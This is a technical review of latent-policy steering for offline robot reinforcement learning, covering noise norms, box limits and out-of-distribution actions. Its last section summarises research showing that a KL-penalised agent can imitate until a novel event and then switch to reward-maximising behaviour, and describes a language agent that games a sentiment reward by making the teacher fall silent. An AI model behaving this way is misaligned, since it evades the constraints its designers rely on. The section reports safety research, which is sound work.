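The latent policy is also limited to noise whose coordinates all lie between −b and b. For three simulated arm tasks with 28 noise coordinates, b was 1.5. Only about 2% of Gaussian draws fall within that limit, so the noise critic trained almost entirely on noise that the latent policy couldn't choose.

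### Does any noise give a familiar action?

Wagenmaker and colleagues give two accounts of what the decoder guarantees. In introducing DSRL, they say that the decoder's actions match the demonstrators' only if the noise is Gaussian. Other noise may break the match, and DSRL relies on this to change the robot's behaviour. In discussing offline learning, however, they argue that the decoder outputs only in-distribution actions "by construction", whatever the noise, so the latent policy needs no penalty for leaving the data.

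These statements are compatible if the first is about density and the second is about support. Choosing the noise would then change how often the robot takes each action, but never produce a new kind of action. But training doesn't ensure that the second statement is true, because the decoder learned only from noise that a Gaussian is likely to produce. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the decoder may be unreliable on other noise, and give this as the reason for the box.

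The DSRL paper recommends a noise limit between 1 and 3 for online learning and between 0.5 and 1.5 for offline learning. It describes the limit as the degree of conservatism, and for the offline experiments it was tuned separately for each task. The limit therefore trades reward against closeness to the data, like the weight on a penalty.

### Results on real robots

A Franka robot arm using a diffusion policy trained on ten human demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 attempts. After about 40 episodes of DSRL, it succeeded in 9 of 10. RLPD, a reinforcement learning method that chooses actions directly, never succeeded with the same amount of practice, even when a person stepped in to correct it.

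DSRL also improved π0, a 3.3-billion-parameter policy that follows plain-language commands such as "turn on the toaster". With DSRL, π0 turned on the toaster in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 5, and put a spoon on a plate in 19 of 20, up from 15.

The offline results were more mixed. DSRL had the best or nearly the best score on about half of the ten OGBench tasks. It scored 53% on a two-cube task, where the next-best method scored 36%, but only 40% in a large maze, where another method scored 91%.

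In the online experiments, real rewards could correct the critic, so the high success rates show that DSRL finds useful actions. Wagenmaker and colleagues did not compare those actions with the demonstrations.

They tested how the decoder's training data affect steering. Policies trained on demonstrations from inexperienced operators took longer to improve but eventually reached about the same success rate, though with somewhat more steps per task. They also warn that a policy trained on very narrow data may offer too few different actions to choose from.

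### Where ordinary noise lies

On the real arm, π0 generates ten actions at a time and takes 32 noise coordinates for each, or 320 in total. The norm of a noise vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Under a standard Gaussian, each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squared norm averages 320. With this many coordinates, the large and small ones balance out, so the norm is usually near √320, or 17.9. About 99% of draws have a norm between 16 and 20, a thin shell called the typical set.

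The Gaussian's density is highest at the all-zero vector, where it is about 10⁶⁹ times as high as at a typical draw. But draws almost never land near that vector, because the region around it has far less volume than the shell where most draws land. The chance of drawing a vector with half the usual norm or less is below 1 in 10⁴⁴. A rule that keeps latents where the prior is densest would therefore favour the all-zero vector, which is atypical and which the decoder never received in training.

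A box limit doesn't match the typical set either. The earlier calculation suggested this for 12 coordinates, and the mismatch is far greater with 320.

| Box limit | Ordinary draws inside the box | Largest norm allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10⁵³ | 17.9 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 26.8 |
| 2 | 3 in 10 million | 35.8 |
| 2.5 | 2% | 44.7 |
| 3 | 42% | 53.7 |

A typical noise vector has about 15 coordinates beyond ±2, so a box that limits each coordinate to ±2 excludes nearly all the noise the decoder trained on. The box still allows the all-zero vector and corners with twice the typical norm. In any number of dimensions, a box limit of b allows norms up to b times the typical one.

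Wagenmaker and colleagues avoid searching all 320 coordinates by having the latent policy output one 32-dimensional vector, which they repeat for each of the ten actions. On the real arm, they limited each coordinate to between -2.5 and 2.5, a range that contains all 32 coordinates in 67% of Gaussian draws. Repeating a Gaussian vector also gives noise with about the same norm as an ordinary 320-dimensional draw, but its pattern is very unusual. The part shared by all ten actions accounts for all of its squared norm, compared with only about a tenth in an ordinary draw.

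### Norm explosion

*Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* describes a "norm explosion" in latent policies trained offline. If nothing limits the latents, training tends to increase their norm, as it did in the preliminary experiments for CNF, and the decoder receives noise unlike anything it trained on.

LPS rescales every latent to a norm of √d, where d is the number of coordinates. It also rescales the Gaussian noise used to train the decoder, so the policy and decoder use the same sphere. ReFORM similarly trains the decoder on the region the policy is limited to, but that region is a ball.

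LPS performed much worse with an ordinary Gaussian or one cut off at ±2. With the ordinary Gaussian, the latents grew during training, as expected. The cut-off version used the same tanh layer as PLAS and LAPO, and its latents often got stuck near the edge of the allowed range, where tanh is almost flat and gradients are very small. The latents in PLAS and LAPO may also move to the edge, although LPS uses a different kind of decoder.

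The decoder trains on all parts of a sphere equally often, which solves the coverage problem that remains with a box. Some latents can still decode to bad actions, because a continuous decoder must pass through the space between two clusters of recorded actions. All points on the sphere have the same prior density, so the density can't be used to identify these latents. LPS outputs a single latent per state and could choose a bad one every time. The paper reports success rates and latent norms but does not compare decoded actions with recorded ones.

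### A critic with the right values and the wrong slopes

LPS also drops DSRL's noise critic. That critic learns to match the action critic's scores, but the latent policy learns from the noise critic's gradient, which is how its score changes as the noise changes. Matching the scores closely doesn't ensure that the gradients match. Suppose the noise critic's error is 0.01 × sin(1000z), where z is the noise. The error is never more than 0.01, but its slope can be as large as 10, which could reverse the direction in which training moves the noise.

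In a two-dimensional toy problem, the noise critic's values looked reasonable, but its gradients often pointed in a different direction from the action critic's. The mismatch was worst near sharp edges in the data. LPS instead computes the action critic's gradient and passes it back through the decoder to the latent. Its decoder produces an action in one step, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through many denoising steps.

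LPS had the highest success rate on all four real-robot tasks, each with 50 demonstrations. DSRL improved on imitation in the simpler tasks but failed in all 20 attempts to plug in a light bulb, which was worse than imitation alone. The comparison used a reimplementation of DSRL that shared the rest of LPS's training method, so these results may not reflect the original at its best.

A more accurate gradient makes the latent policy follow the action critic more closely, including its mistakes. If the critic overrates an action between two clusters, LPS should be better than DSRL at finding it. The better gradient therefore helps the policy use the critic, but doesn't bring the decoded actions closer to the training data.

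### How much change in norm a decoder tolerates

*LoRN* (Liu, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the norm directly. It multiplied ordinary Gaussian noise by a factor c, which changes the norm but not the direction, and recorded how often the robot succeeded.

They were especially interested in world-action models, which predict future video together with the robot's actions. One such model, Cosmos3-Edge, takes video noise with 506,880 dimensions. The norms of ordinary draws vary by only 0.1% in that many dimensions, compared with 13% for a small diffusion policy whose noise has 28 dimensions.

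Every decoder failed when the norm was far enough from typical, but the range each one tolerated varied greatly. Cosmos3-Edge failed when c was below 0.95 or above 1.05. DreamZero-14B, another world-action model, did as well as usual with c from 0.1 to 1.2 but had failed by 1.5. Diffusion policies for Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, did best with norms below typical.

Even a mild box limit on the noise might be a problem for Cosmos3-Edge, which tolerated norms only within 5% of typical. Random draws from a Gaussian cut off at ±2 have norms about 12% below typical. When Liu and colleagues applied DSRL's way of choosing noise to Cosmos3-Edge's video noise, the norms were 0.003 times the typical value, and the robot never succeeded.

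Their own method, LoRN, has the latent policy choose only a direction d, usually from a fixed random subspace of 32 dimensions. It then mixes that direction with fresh Gaussian noise ε:

z = √(1 − s²) ε + s√N d.

Here N is the number of noise coordinates, and s, between 0 and 1, sets how much the policy controls the noise. The fresh noise contributes (1 − s²)N to the expected squared norm and the chosen direction contributes s²N, so the total is N for any s. At s = 0 the robot behaves as it did before training, and at s = 1 the chosen direction determines the noise completely.

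They compared this with additive steering, which keeps all of the fresh noise and adds the policy's choice on top. Given the same choice and fresh noise, the resulting vector points in the same direction as LoRN's but is longer. With Cosmos3-Edge and s capped at 0.9, LoRN succeeded 46% of the time on one task and 37% on another. Additive steering produced vectors with about 1.7 times the typical norm and never succeeded on either task. The two policies were trained separately, so their choices may also have differed. Still, together with the scaling test, this is strong evidence that the norm alone can make a decoder fail.

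π0 and the Robomimic diffusion policies were more tolerant. On seven tasks with these policies, additive steering matched LoRN every time when the norm was 1.15 times typical, and on five of the tasks at 1.5 times. At 2.3 times, it did worse than the original policy on every task.

Across ten combinations of world-action model and task, average success was 43% without steering, 50% when DSRL steered the action noise, and 69% when LoRN steered the video noise. Video noise was the more powerful input, since redrawing it changed the robot's actions three to six times as much as redrawing the action noise did. All these tests measured task success, so they are only indirect evidence of how close the decoded actions were to the data.

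### Is noise near zero safer?

*Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that noise closer to zero tends to map to more in-distribution actions, which seems to suggest the opposite.

The method starts with a crude instruction from a person or an AI model, such as "move left", which software turns into a rough action. The flow policy then runs backwards from that action to the corresponding noise, and forwards again to a new action, in ten steps each way. Infinitely many steps would recover the rough action, but with only ten, small errors shift the result, usually toward something the policy might have done by itself.

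Tang and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with seven-dimensional actions in four clusters, where they could calculate the probability density of any action exactly. They started from actions near the centre, where the data were sparse. Running the flow backwards and forwards raised the density of these actions on average. Using fewer steps raised it more but also moved the actions farther from the original request. Unlike the other steering studies, this one compares decoded actions with a known data distribution, though a toy problem may not be representative of real robots.

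The claim about noise near zero comes from a separate analysis of π0.5, a successor to π0. For the same camera images, Tang and colleagues ran the flow backwards from π0.5's own actions and from actions recorded on tasks it hadn't trained on. The policy's own actions mapped to noise with smaller norms, so Tang and colleagues treat a small norm as a rough sign that an action is in distribution. They also describe noise with a smaller norm as more likely to be drawn, which confuses density with typicality.

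Their result shows that unfamiliar actions tend to need larger noise, but whether shrinking the noise makes an action more familiar depends on the data.

All-zero noise, the densest point of the prior, can decode to the most probable action or to one far from the data. If the recorded actions in some state form a single Gaussian cluster, a perfect flow can decode z to the cluster's mean plus z times its standard deviation, so zero noise gives the mean, which is the most probable action. If the actions form two equal clusters at −10 and 10, as in LAPO's test, then by symmetry a perfect flow from Gaussian noise decodes zero noise to an action of 0, halfway between the clusters, where there are no data.

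Datres and colleagues found that most simulated robot datasets have only about one cluster of actions per state. In that case, smaller noise gives steadier, more average movements, which may explain why small noise norms worked well for the Robomimic policies.

The two studies' measurements are compatible. Tang and colleagues worked back from actions to noise in π0.5, while Liu and colleagues measured how noise affected task success in other models, two of which also did well with small norms. But noise nearer zero isn't always safer, since Cosmos3-Edge failed as soon as the norm dropped by more than 5%.

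Another of Tang and colleagues' experiments counts against such a rule. They steered π0.5 with actions from an expert policy, then added Gaussian noise to the latents they had found. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 or 2 substantially improved success, which they had not expected. A standard deviation of 2 typically makes the latent's norm at least twice that of an ordinary draw. So for this policy, larger noise sometimes improved performance, whether or not it made the actions less familiar.

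### The right norm in an unusual direction

A decoder's failure when the norm is wrong doesn't show that it will work whenever the norm is right, because the direction may also matter. Every direction is equally likely under a standard Gaussian, so a direction can be unusual only by having a pattern that random draws almost never have, such as repeated noise.

Liu and colleagues tested this with π0 before training the latent policy, when its choices were still random. The table shows success at picking up a box of cream cheese and at passing a cube from one robot hand to the other.

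| Noise given to π0 | Cream cheese | Cube transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian noise | 29% | 71% |
| Random subspace, s = 1 | 29% | 69% |
| Repeated pattern, s = 0.5 | 20% | 62% |
| Repeated pattern, s = 1 | 4% | 24% |
| DSRL, also repeated | 5% | 22% |

At s = 1 there is no fresh noise, and the random and repeated versions have the same norm, so only the repetition can explain the large drop in success. A latent can therefore have a typical norm and prior density and still be one that the decoder handles badly.

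After training, DSRL still succeeded about 98% of the time on both tasks using repeated noise. Some repeated vectors evidently decode to good actions, and reinforcement learning with a real or simulated robot can find them. An offline agent would have to rely on its critic to tell these vectors from the many that fail.

Tang and colleagues also found little loss of success when they averaged the noise from their reversed actions over all the steps of the plan and repeated the average. This is a weaker test of direction because averaging can also reduce the norm. Their original noise was also already similar from step to step, so repeating its average was a smaller change than repeating a random vector.

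The other two studies don't isolate the effect of the noise's direction. DSRL's original experiments used repeated noise with π0 but let the norm vary inside a box. LPS fixes the norm and lets the policy choose any direction, but its experiments compare the sphere with other latent distributions and don't compare ordinary directions on the sphere with unusual ones.

Liu and colleagues describe "golden ticket" search, an earlier method that looks for one fixed noise vector that improves a robot policy in many states. Always using the same vector is as far from random sampling as possible, yet it can work better than random sampling. So always choosing the same direction need not break the decoder.

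In a related test, Liu and colleagues hid the robot's observations from the latent policy, so it had to use the same distribution of noise in every state. On the cream cheese task, success was still around 95%, only 2 to 4 percentage points lower than with observations. The original π0 succeeded 29% of the time, so a fixed preference for certain noise produced nearly all of the improvement on this task. On five of the other six tasks, hiding the observations lowered success by 21 to 64 points, so the best noise usually depends on the state.

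If one noise direction can make a robot succeed almost everywhere, another with the same norm could presumably make it fail almost everywhere. For LoRN, Liu and colleagues prove that if a share p of noise vectors improves on the original policy in some state, the probability that a random r-dimensional subspace contains none of them is at most (1 − p)ʳ. For p = 20% and r = 32, that is less than 0.1%, which is why such a small subspace is enough. But the same bound applies to any region of the noise space that size, whether its effects are good or bad. If a tenth of the noise decodes to actions that the critic overrates, the subspace has at least a 96% chance of including some of it, and the latent policy will be trained to find it.

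## C-LAP: what happens in states the data never reached

Limiting the latent doesn't limit the decoder's other input, the state, and once a robot starts to act, it can reach states that aren't in the data. If a soup pot has slid halfway off the hob and the logs contain no such scene, the decoder has to extrapolate, even from the most typical latent.

It is unclear what "in distribution" means for an action in a state the data never reached. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the support of an unrecorded state as empty, so every action there is outside it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "out-of-distribution action" only for states in the dataset and treats unfamiliar states as a separate problem. Under either definition, constraining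 the latent cannot make the action in distribution. But almost every camera image is new in some detail, so in practice an unfamiliar state must mean one far from anything recorded.

In *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Alles, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2024) argue that a latent limit can also help keep an agent out of unfamiliar states, because an agent that takes only familiar actions will rarely reach them. Their method, C-LAP, models observations and actions together.

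### How C-LAP works

C-LAP learns a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe next. Most world models take the actions as given. This one also learns which actions usually occur in each situation. The method goes as follows:

1. Train the world model on recorded sequences. One encoder summarises the observations so far as a state vector *s*, and another turns each action into a latent *z*, given *s*. Decoders reconstruct the observation from *s* and the action from *s* and *z*.
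2. Alongside these, train one network to predict the next state and another to predict the latent from the state alone. The second is the latent prior, a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s). The model also learns to predict rewards and the end of an episode.
3. Start from a recorded state and let the latent policy act inside the model for five steps, or ten in mazes. The robot itself doesn't move.
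4. Train a critic on the imagined rewards, and train the policy by passing the gradient of the estimated values back through the imagined steps.

The policy doesn't output the latent directly. It outputs a number *y* between −1 and 1 for each coordinate, and C-LAP computes

z = μ(s) + b · σ(s) · y.

If the prior for a latent coordinate has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1 in some state, and b is 2, that coordinate must lie between 0.2 and 0.6. These limits form a box like the one in PLAS, except that its position and size depend on the state. C-LAP uses 12 latent coordinates, so the corners of its box are as atypical of the prior as the corners of the PLAS box.

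The limit may need to depend on the state, because evidence suggests that a latent can be familiar in one state and unusable in another. In *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied latents that a network learns from video, each representing a change in the scene. They took latents that a simulated robot arm could carry out in one state and searched for actions that would produce the same latents from other states. In 73% of cases, the closest match they found was outside their tolerance. A longer search might have found more matches, and these latents come from video instead of recorded actions.

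### Scores and value estimates

The table shows average D4RL scores. MOPO and MOBILE also use world models, but they penalise uncertain predictions instead of limiting a latent.

| Tasks | PLAS | MOPO | MOBILE | C-LAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three walking robots, 12 datasets | 74 | 76 | 93 | 89 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes, 4 datasets | 20 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

C-LAP did especially well when the robot had only camera images. It averaged 58.8 over eight datasets, while the next-best method averaged 31.5. It scored lower than an earlier method on two of the eight, both of which contained varied data from a policy that was still learning. Alles and colleagues chose b separately for each dataset.

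Without the limit, the policy could choose any latent. On the Walker2d robot, scores then collapsed and the critic's estimates rose far above the values in the data. Training also collapsed with a limit of b = 10, but varying b between 0.5 and 3 made little difference on most datasets. With the usual limits, C-LAP's value estimates stayed close to the reference values from the data, except on one dataset where the policy also performed better than the data.

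This is good evidence that a latent limit prevents runaway value estimates in training. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar states, because the estimates come from short imagined trajectories that begin in recorded states.

In one test, Alles and colleagues took a single expert trajectory of the one-legged Hopper robot, found the 20 most similar recorded observations for each step, and compared the actions recorded there with actions decoded from random draws from the prior. This tests the prior and decoder in familiar states, but not the latents that a trained policy chooses or any state outside the data.

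In states outside the data, the formula for *z* still holds exactly, but μ(s), σ(s) and the decoder's output are extrapolations. The prior can therefore be wrong even when the latent is at its mean.

### How familiar actions lead to unfamiliar states

Suppose each recorded stroke of the soup robot nudges the pot a millimetre to the left or right, equally often. After 100 strokes the nudges mostly cancel, and the pot is typically about 1 cm from where it started. A policy that always picks a leftward stroke moves the pot 10 cm. That sequence was uncommon in the logs, but a support constraint on single actions would allow it because each stroke was common, at least until the pot moved beyond its recorded positions.

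Occasional unfamiliar actions also become likely over a long episode. In LAPO's two-Gaussian test, 0.38% of random latents decoded to actions between the clusters. If each step has that chance of an unfamiliar action, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0038)ⁿ.

| Steps | Chance of at least one unfamiliar action |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 3.7% |
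| 200 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

At this rate, fewer than one in fifty of C-LAP's five-step imagined trajectories would contain such an action, but about half of 200-step episodes would. Short trajectories keep the world model's errors from building up, but they also give the policy little practice at dealing with the consequences of a mistake.

If steps aren't independent, the chance of at least one bad action in 200 steps could be anywhere from 0.38% to 76%, even with the same average rate of 0.38% per step. It is lowest if the bad actions fill every step of a few episodes, and highest if no episode has more than one. A trained policy's per-step rate could also be much higher or lower.

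What happens after the first unfamiliar action may matter more. Suppose each unfamiliar action takes the robot into an unfamiliar state, and the robot then has a fixed chance of getting back at each step. In the long run, the robot spends about 0.75% of its time in unfamiliar states if that chance is 50%, and about 28% if it is 1%. A latent limit can make departures less frequent, but it doesn't help the robot return.

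### When the model imagines a familiar state

A world model can predict a familiar state when the agent is heading somewhere new, so its predictions may not reveal that the state is new. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two regions, one of which the car never entered in the training data. When the model had to predict the car driving into that region, the next predicted image showed the car somewhere else, in a safe place.

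Checking only the predicted state would therefore miss the problem. The same could happen in C-LAP's imagined trajectories, since its model has also learned to produce states like those in the data. A policy might then get high value estimates for actions that lead to states the model can't represent.

Seo and colleagues instead check the transition. They use several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and treat strong disagreement between the predictions as a failure to avoid. They set the disagreement threshold using held-out familiar trajectories, which guarantees that most familiar transitions will pass. Unfamiliar transitions are caught only if the networks disagree enough about them, which isn't guaranteed. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the filter detected risky situations early and steered the robot back toward familiar behaviour.

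### Reference policies that are too certain

A KL penalty limits how far the policy departs from a reference distribution, so it is only as useful as that reference. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) examined what the reference does in unfamiliar states. Their agents learn by acting and are penalized for diverging from a reference policy trained on expert demonstrations. This reference policy is a network that outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over actions.

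On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the variance was small along the expert's trajectories and fell almost to zero elsewhere. Ideally, it would have grown away from the demonstrations, where the network has less information. But training rewards the network only for fitting the demonstrations and doesn't constrain its output in other states.

For a policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a reference with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the penalty per coordinate is

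KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½.

Suppose the policy and reference means differ by 0.5 and the policy's standard deviation is 0.1. If the reference's standard deviation, σ₀, is 0.5, the divergence is 1.6 nats. If σ₀ is 0.01, the divergence is about 1,300 nats. Rudner and colleagues prove that the training gradient also explodes as σ₀ shrinks, because its pull toward the reference grows as 1/σ₀². In this example, that pull would become 2,500 times stronger. The penalty therefore forces the agent to copy the reference most closely in the states where the reference has the least support in the data.

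To confirm that the variance was responsible, they fixed the reference's mean at a policy that reached 60% of optimal performance and changed only its variance. As they reduced the variance, the penalty and gradients grew and the agent learned poorly or not at all.

Setting a minimum variance keeps the numbers finite, but the penalty still pulls the agent toward bad guesses. Averaging several networks didn't help enough either. All the references had the same mean actions, but those whose variance came from neural networks led to at most 20% success at opening the door, while a Gaussian process, whose variance grows away from the data, led to nearly 100%.

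These experiments penalise actions directly, without a latent prior. PLAS and FLP use the same standard Gaussian in every state, so its variance can't collapse, but it also can't indicate that a state is unfamiliar. The priors in SPiRL and C-LAP are networks that predict a mean and standard deviation from the state, much like the networks that failed in these experiments. If σ(s) shrank toward zero in an unfamiliar state, C-LAP's box would shrink with it, and the policy would have to follow the prior's predicted mean whatever *y* it chose. If σ(s) grew, the policy could choose from a wider range of latents, with no data to show what they decode to. The C-LAP experiments don't show how σ(s) behaves away from the data.

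The Gaussian process may also work poorly for offline learning. Its variance is large in unfamiliar states, which weakens the penalty there and lets the agent explore. This is useful if the agent can correct its mistakes using real rewards. Offline, the weaker penalty would give the critic more influence in the states where the critic's estimates are least reliable.

### Limits that look ahead

Another approach is to restrict where an action can lead. In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) explain why checking at each step only that the state-action pair is common enough in the data can fail, even when the agent knows the data distribution perfectly.

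One of their examples has a robot on a line, here with positions from −10 to 10. It starts at 0 and earns a reward for moving right. Half the recordings go left to −10, where the robot stands still. The others go right to 10, where it does one of, say, 100 different things. Each recorded combination of position and action has a probability of 1 in 22, except those at the right end, which have 1 in 2,200 each. A planner that looks ten steps ahead and requires common actions will go right, because all ten steps are common. It then reaches 10, where every available action is rare. Looking further ahead would help here, but for any fixed planning length, some dataset causes the same failure.

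A Lyapunov density model gives each action a score based on the rarest moment of the best future that can follow it:

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [max over t of −log P(sₜ, aₜ)].

P is the probability density of the data, so a high G means the agent will have to pass through something rare. In the example, the first step left scores ln 22, or 3.1, and the first step right scores ln 2,200, or 7.7. A limit of 4 therefore rules out the first step right.

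Kang and colleagues prove that if an action's score is within the limit, some action in the next state will be too, so an agent that keeps to the limit never has to leave the well-covered region. They train the model much like a critic, by repeatedly moving G(s, a) toward the larger of −log P(s, a) and the lowest score available from the next state.

The guarantee assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Errors in the density estimate and in G weaken it. If training discounts the future by γ, the limit loosens over time even without those errors. With γ = 0.99, a lower limit of −5 on the log density drops to −13.7 after 100 steps. The density estimate may also be poor in unfamiliar regions. For example, the flow that Slack and colleagues tested assigned high likelihood to unsafe actions missing from its training data. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based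 Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses a learned density model to keep policies in regions the data covers well, and its performance guarantee depends on the density error too.

Kang and colleagues tested their model on a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated patient with diabetes. With the best threshold for each method, their model led to higher reward on all three than a plain density limit, a limit based on disagreement between models, or no limit. Very strict thresholds kept the hopper in familiar states by making it stand still, so it made no progress.

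The experiments had no direct measure of whether the agent left the data, so they used failures such as falling over as a substitute. For the hopper and the lander, states that ended an episode early were also labelled low-density by hand during training, which may have given the model an advantage on this measure. The planner looked only one step ahead, so a plain density limit could not account for later trouble.

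### Steering back to the data

State correction trains the policy to return to familiar states after leaving them. Mao and colleagues give three ways a robot can end up in an unfamiliar state: an unfamiliar action, chance (including an unusual starting state), or a disturbance such as wind or a person bumping into it. Even a perfect limit on actions would prevent only the first of these.

Their method, SCAS, adds a little noise to a recorded state *s* to get a slightly unfamiliar state *ŝ*. A learned model predicts where the policy's action would lead from *ŝ*, and training penalises the squared distance between that prediction and the recorded next state *s′*. The penalty has a weight of

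exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))),

where V is the critic's estimate of a state's value and α is 5. A recorded step that raises the value by 0.2 gets a weight of 2.7, and one that lowers it by 0.2 gets 0.37. The policy therefore learns to return to good recorded states in preference to bad ones.

In the clearest test, Mao and colleagues deleted all data from a quarter of a simple maze's area and started the agent there. SCAS took an average of 22.8 steps to get out, compared with 37.7 for IQL, which has no state correction. They also plotted the states visited by trained HalfCheetah policies alongside those in the data. Almost all of SCAS's states fell among the recorded ones, while two other methods often reached low-value states outside them. The plot is only approximate because it uses t-SNE, but it compares the agent's behaviour with the data, which most experiments on latent policies don't do.

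SCAS also scored higher than SDC and OSR, two earlier methods that steer back to the data without favouring high-value states. On 12 datasets for walking robots, SCAS averaged 68, SDC 60 and OSR 51. On six mazes for a four-legged robot, the averages were 68, 48 and 31. When the researchers added noise to the robots' actions during testing, SCAS lost less performance than the methods they compared it with.

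SCAS depends on its learned model being right about states just outside the data. The training noise is small (standard deviation 0.003), and much larger noise made performance worse. Getting out of a region of a simple maze that has no data doesn't show that a robot could recover from a falling pot. *RAD* (2025) reports a harder test of a method that looks up good recorded states and steers toward them. The researchers removed from the data every trajectory that entered one corner of a four-legged robot's maze, then started the robot in that corner. The method did better than the others they tested.

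State correction can conflict with a limit on actions. *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets actions be unfamiliar and requires only that they lead to recorded states. The soup robot could then push a sliding pot back onto the hob even if nobody in the logs had done so. But a fixed decoder trained on those logs may not produce that push from any latent within the limit.

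## A language agent held close to a learned imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an agent under a KL penalty could end up far from the behaviour in the data. This could happen even if a latent space added no error of its own, with no holes, no decoded actions falling between clusters, and a KL penalty that measured exactly how far the actions had moved.

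The language agent has no latent prior. It chooses its actions directly (pieces of text, in the experiment), and its penalty measures how far those choices diverge from a learned imitator, which predicts what a trusted demonstrator would do next. The result still matters for latent penalties because, by the data-processing inequality, even the best of them keeps actions close only to the decoder's imitation of the data. It therefore shares any weakness of a penalty toward an imitator.

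### What an uncertain imitator allows

As with a decoder and its data, staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the demonstrator. Training the imitator makes only KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) small. Suppose the demonstrator never tips over the soup pot but the imitator gives tipping a 1% chance. That divergence is 0.01 nats, but if an agent copies the imitator exactly, KL(agent ‖ demonstrator) is infinite.

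Better learning doesn't remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that could describe the demonstrator. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^-n, so shorter programs get more weight. The imitator then multiplies each weight by the probability the program gave to the demonstrator's actual choices, and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No computer can run this method, called Solomonoff induction, exactly, but it is a standard model of very careful, open-minded reasoning.

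An open-minded imitator has to stay uncertain about situations it hasn't seen. One program might describe a cook who always stirs, and a slightly longer one might describe a cook who stirs until the first power cut and then tips over the pot. If the power has never failed, both programs fit the records equally well, and the imitator favours the first only because it is shorter.

### The theorem

The agent has a single long life without restarts. Trusted people choose the first actions, and the agent then takes over and tries to maximise a utility function U, which scores whole histories between 0 and 1. U imperfectly captures what the designers want, so they would like the penalty to stop the agent from getting a nearly maximal score. The KL divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions together, for the sequence of observations that makes it largest.

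The theorem says that when a simple event happens for the first time, some policy gets nearly maximal utility while staying fairly close to the imitator, however well the demonstrator behaved. For an event E that first happens after history h, and any target v below the best achievable value, there is a policy π that scores more than v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ Δ ln 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h)) + d.

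Here ξ is the Bayesian imitator, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and d is a constant for the planning code. The number v ξ(h), the target times the probability of the history, tells the planner when to stop searching. (The proof gives this bound; the printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which makes it about twice as loose.)

The proof goes as follows:

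1. Take any program that describes the demonstrator. Write a variant that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it.
2. The variant is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
3. Both programs made the same predictions before E, so the data cannot have changed that ratio.
4. Add up the variants of all the programs. Together they hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight, so the imitator gives every sequence of future actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it.
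5. The logarithm of the probability ratio therefore never exceeds Δ ln 2, and neither does its average, the KL divergence.

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data can only make simple events familiar, so that the remaining new ones take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the time step as the event, since step 10¹⁰⁰ is new when it arrives but has a very short description. An agent can imitate until such a step, keep its budget, and then switch to other behavior.

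It is hard to say how large Δ would be in practice. A 1,000-bit program would give a bound of 693 nats, so the theorem doesn't show that a lifetime budget of 10 or 20 nats would fail. But an average limit of 0.5 nats per decision, like some of the robot budgets, would allow a total of 693 nats after about 1,400 decisions.

Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. A total variation limit of 0.01, unlike any finite KL limit, would let an agent tip over the pot 1% of the time even if its reference were the demonstrator rather than an imitator.

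### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. An episode lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reference for the KL penalty was Mixtral's own prediction of the teacher's lines.

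They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a weight that worked. Once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a heavier penalty stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode into the policy network.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher led to an empty reply from the student, which the program rated as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few lines. After several empty lines, more of them were likely under Mixtral, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't ensure silence, but it used nearly its whole budget to make silence more likely.

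A policy that always did something the imitator does once in 22,000 conversations would have a divergence of 10 nats from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so they infer that the agent was farther from real teachers than from Mixtral. That is a plausible guess, but they didn't measure the agent's divergence from real teachers.

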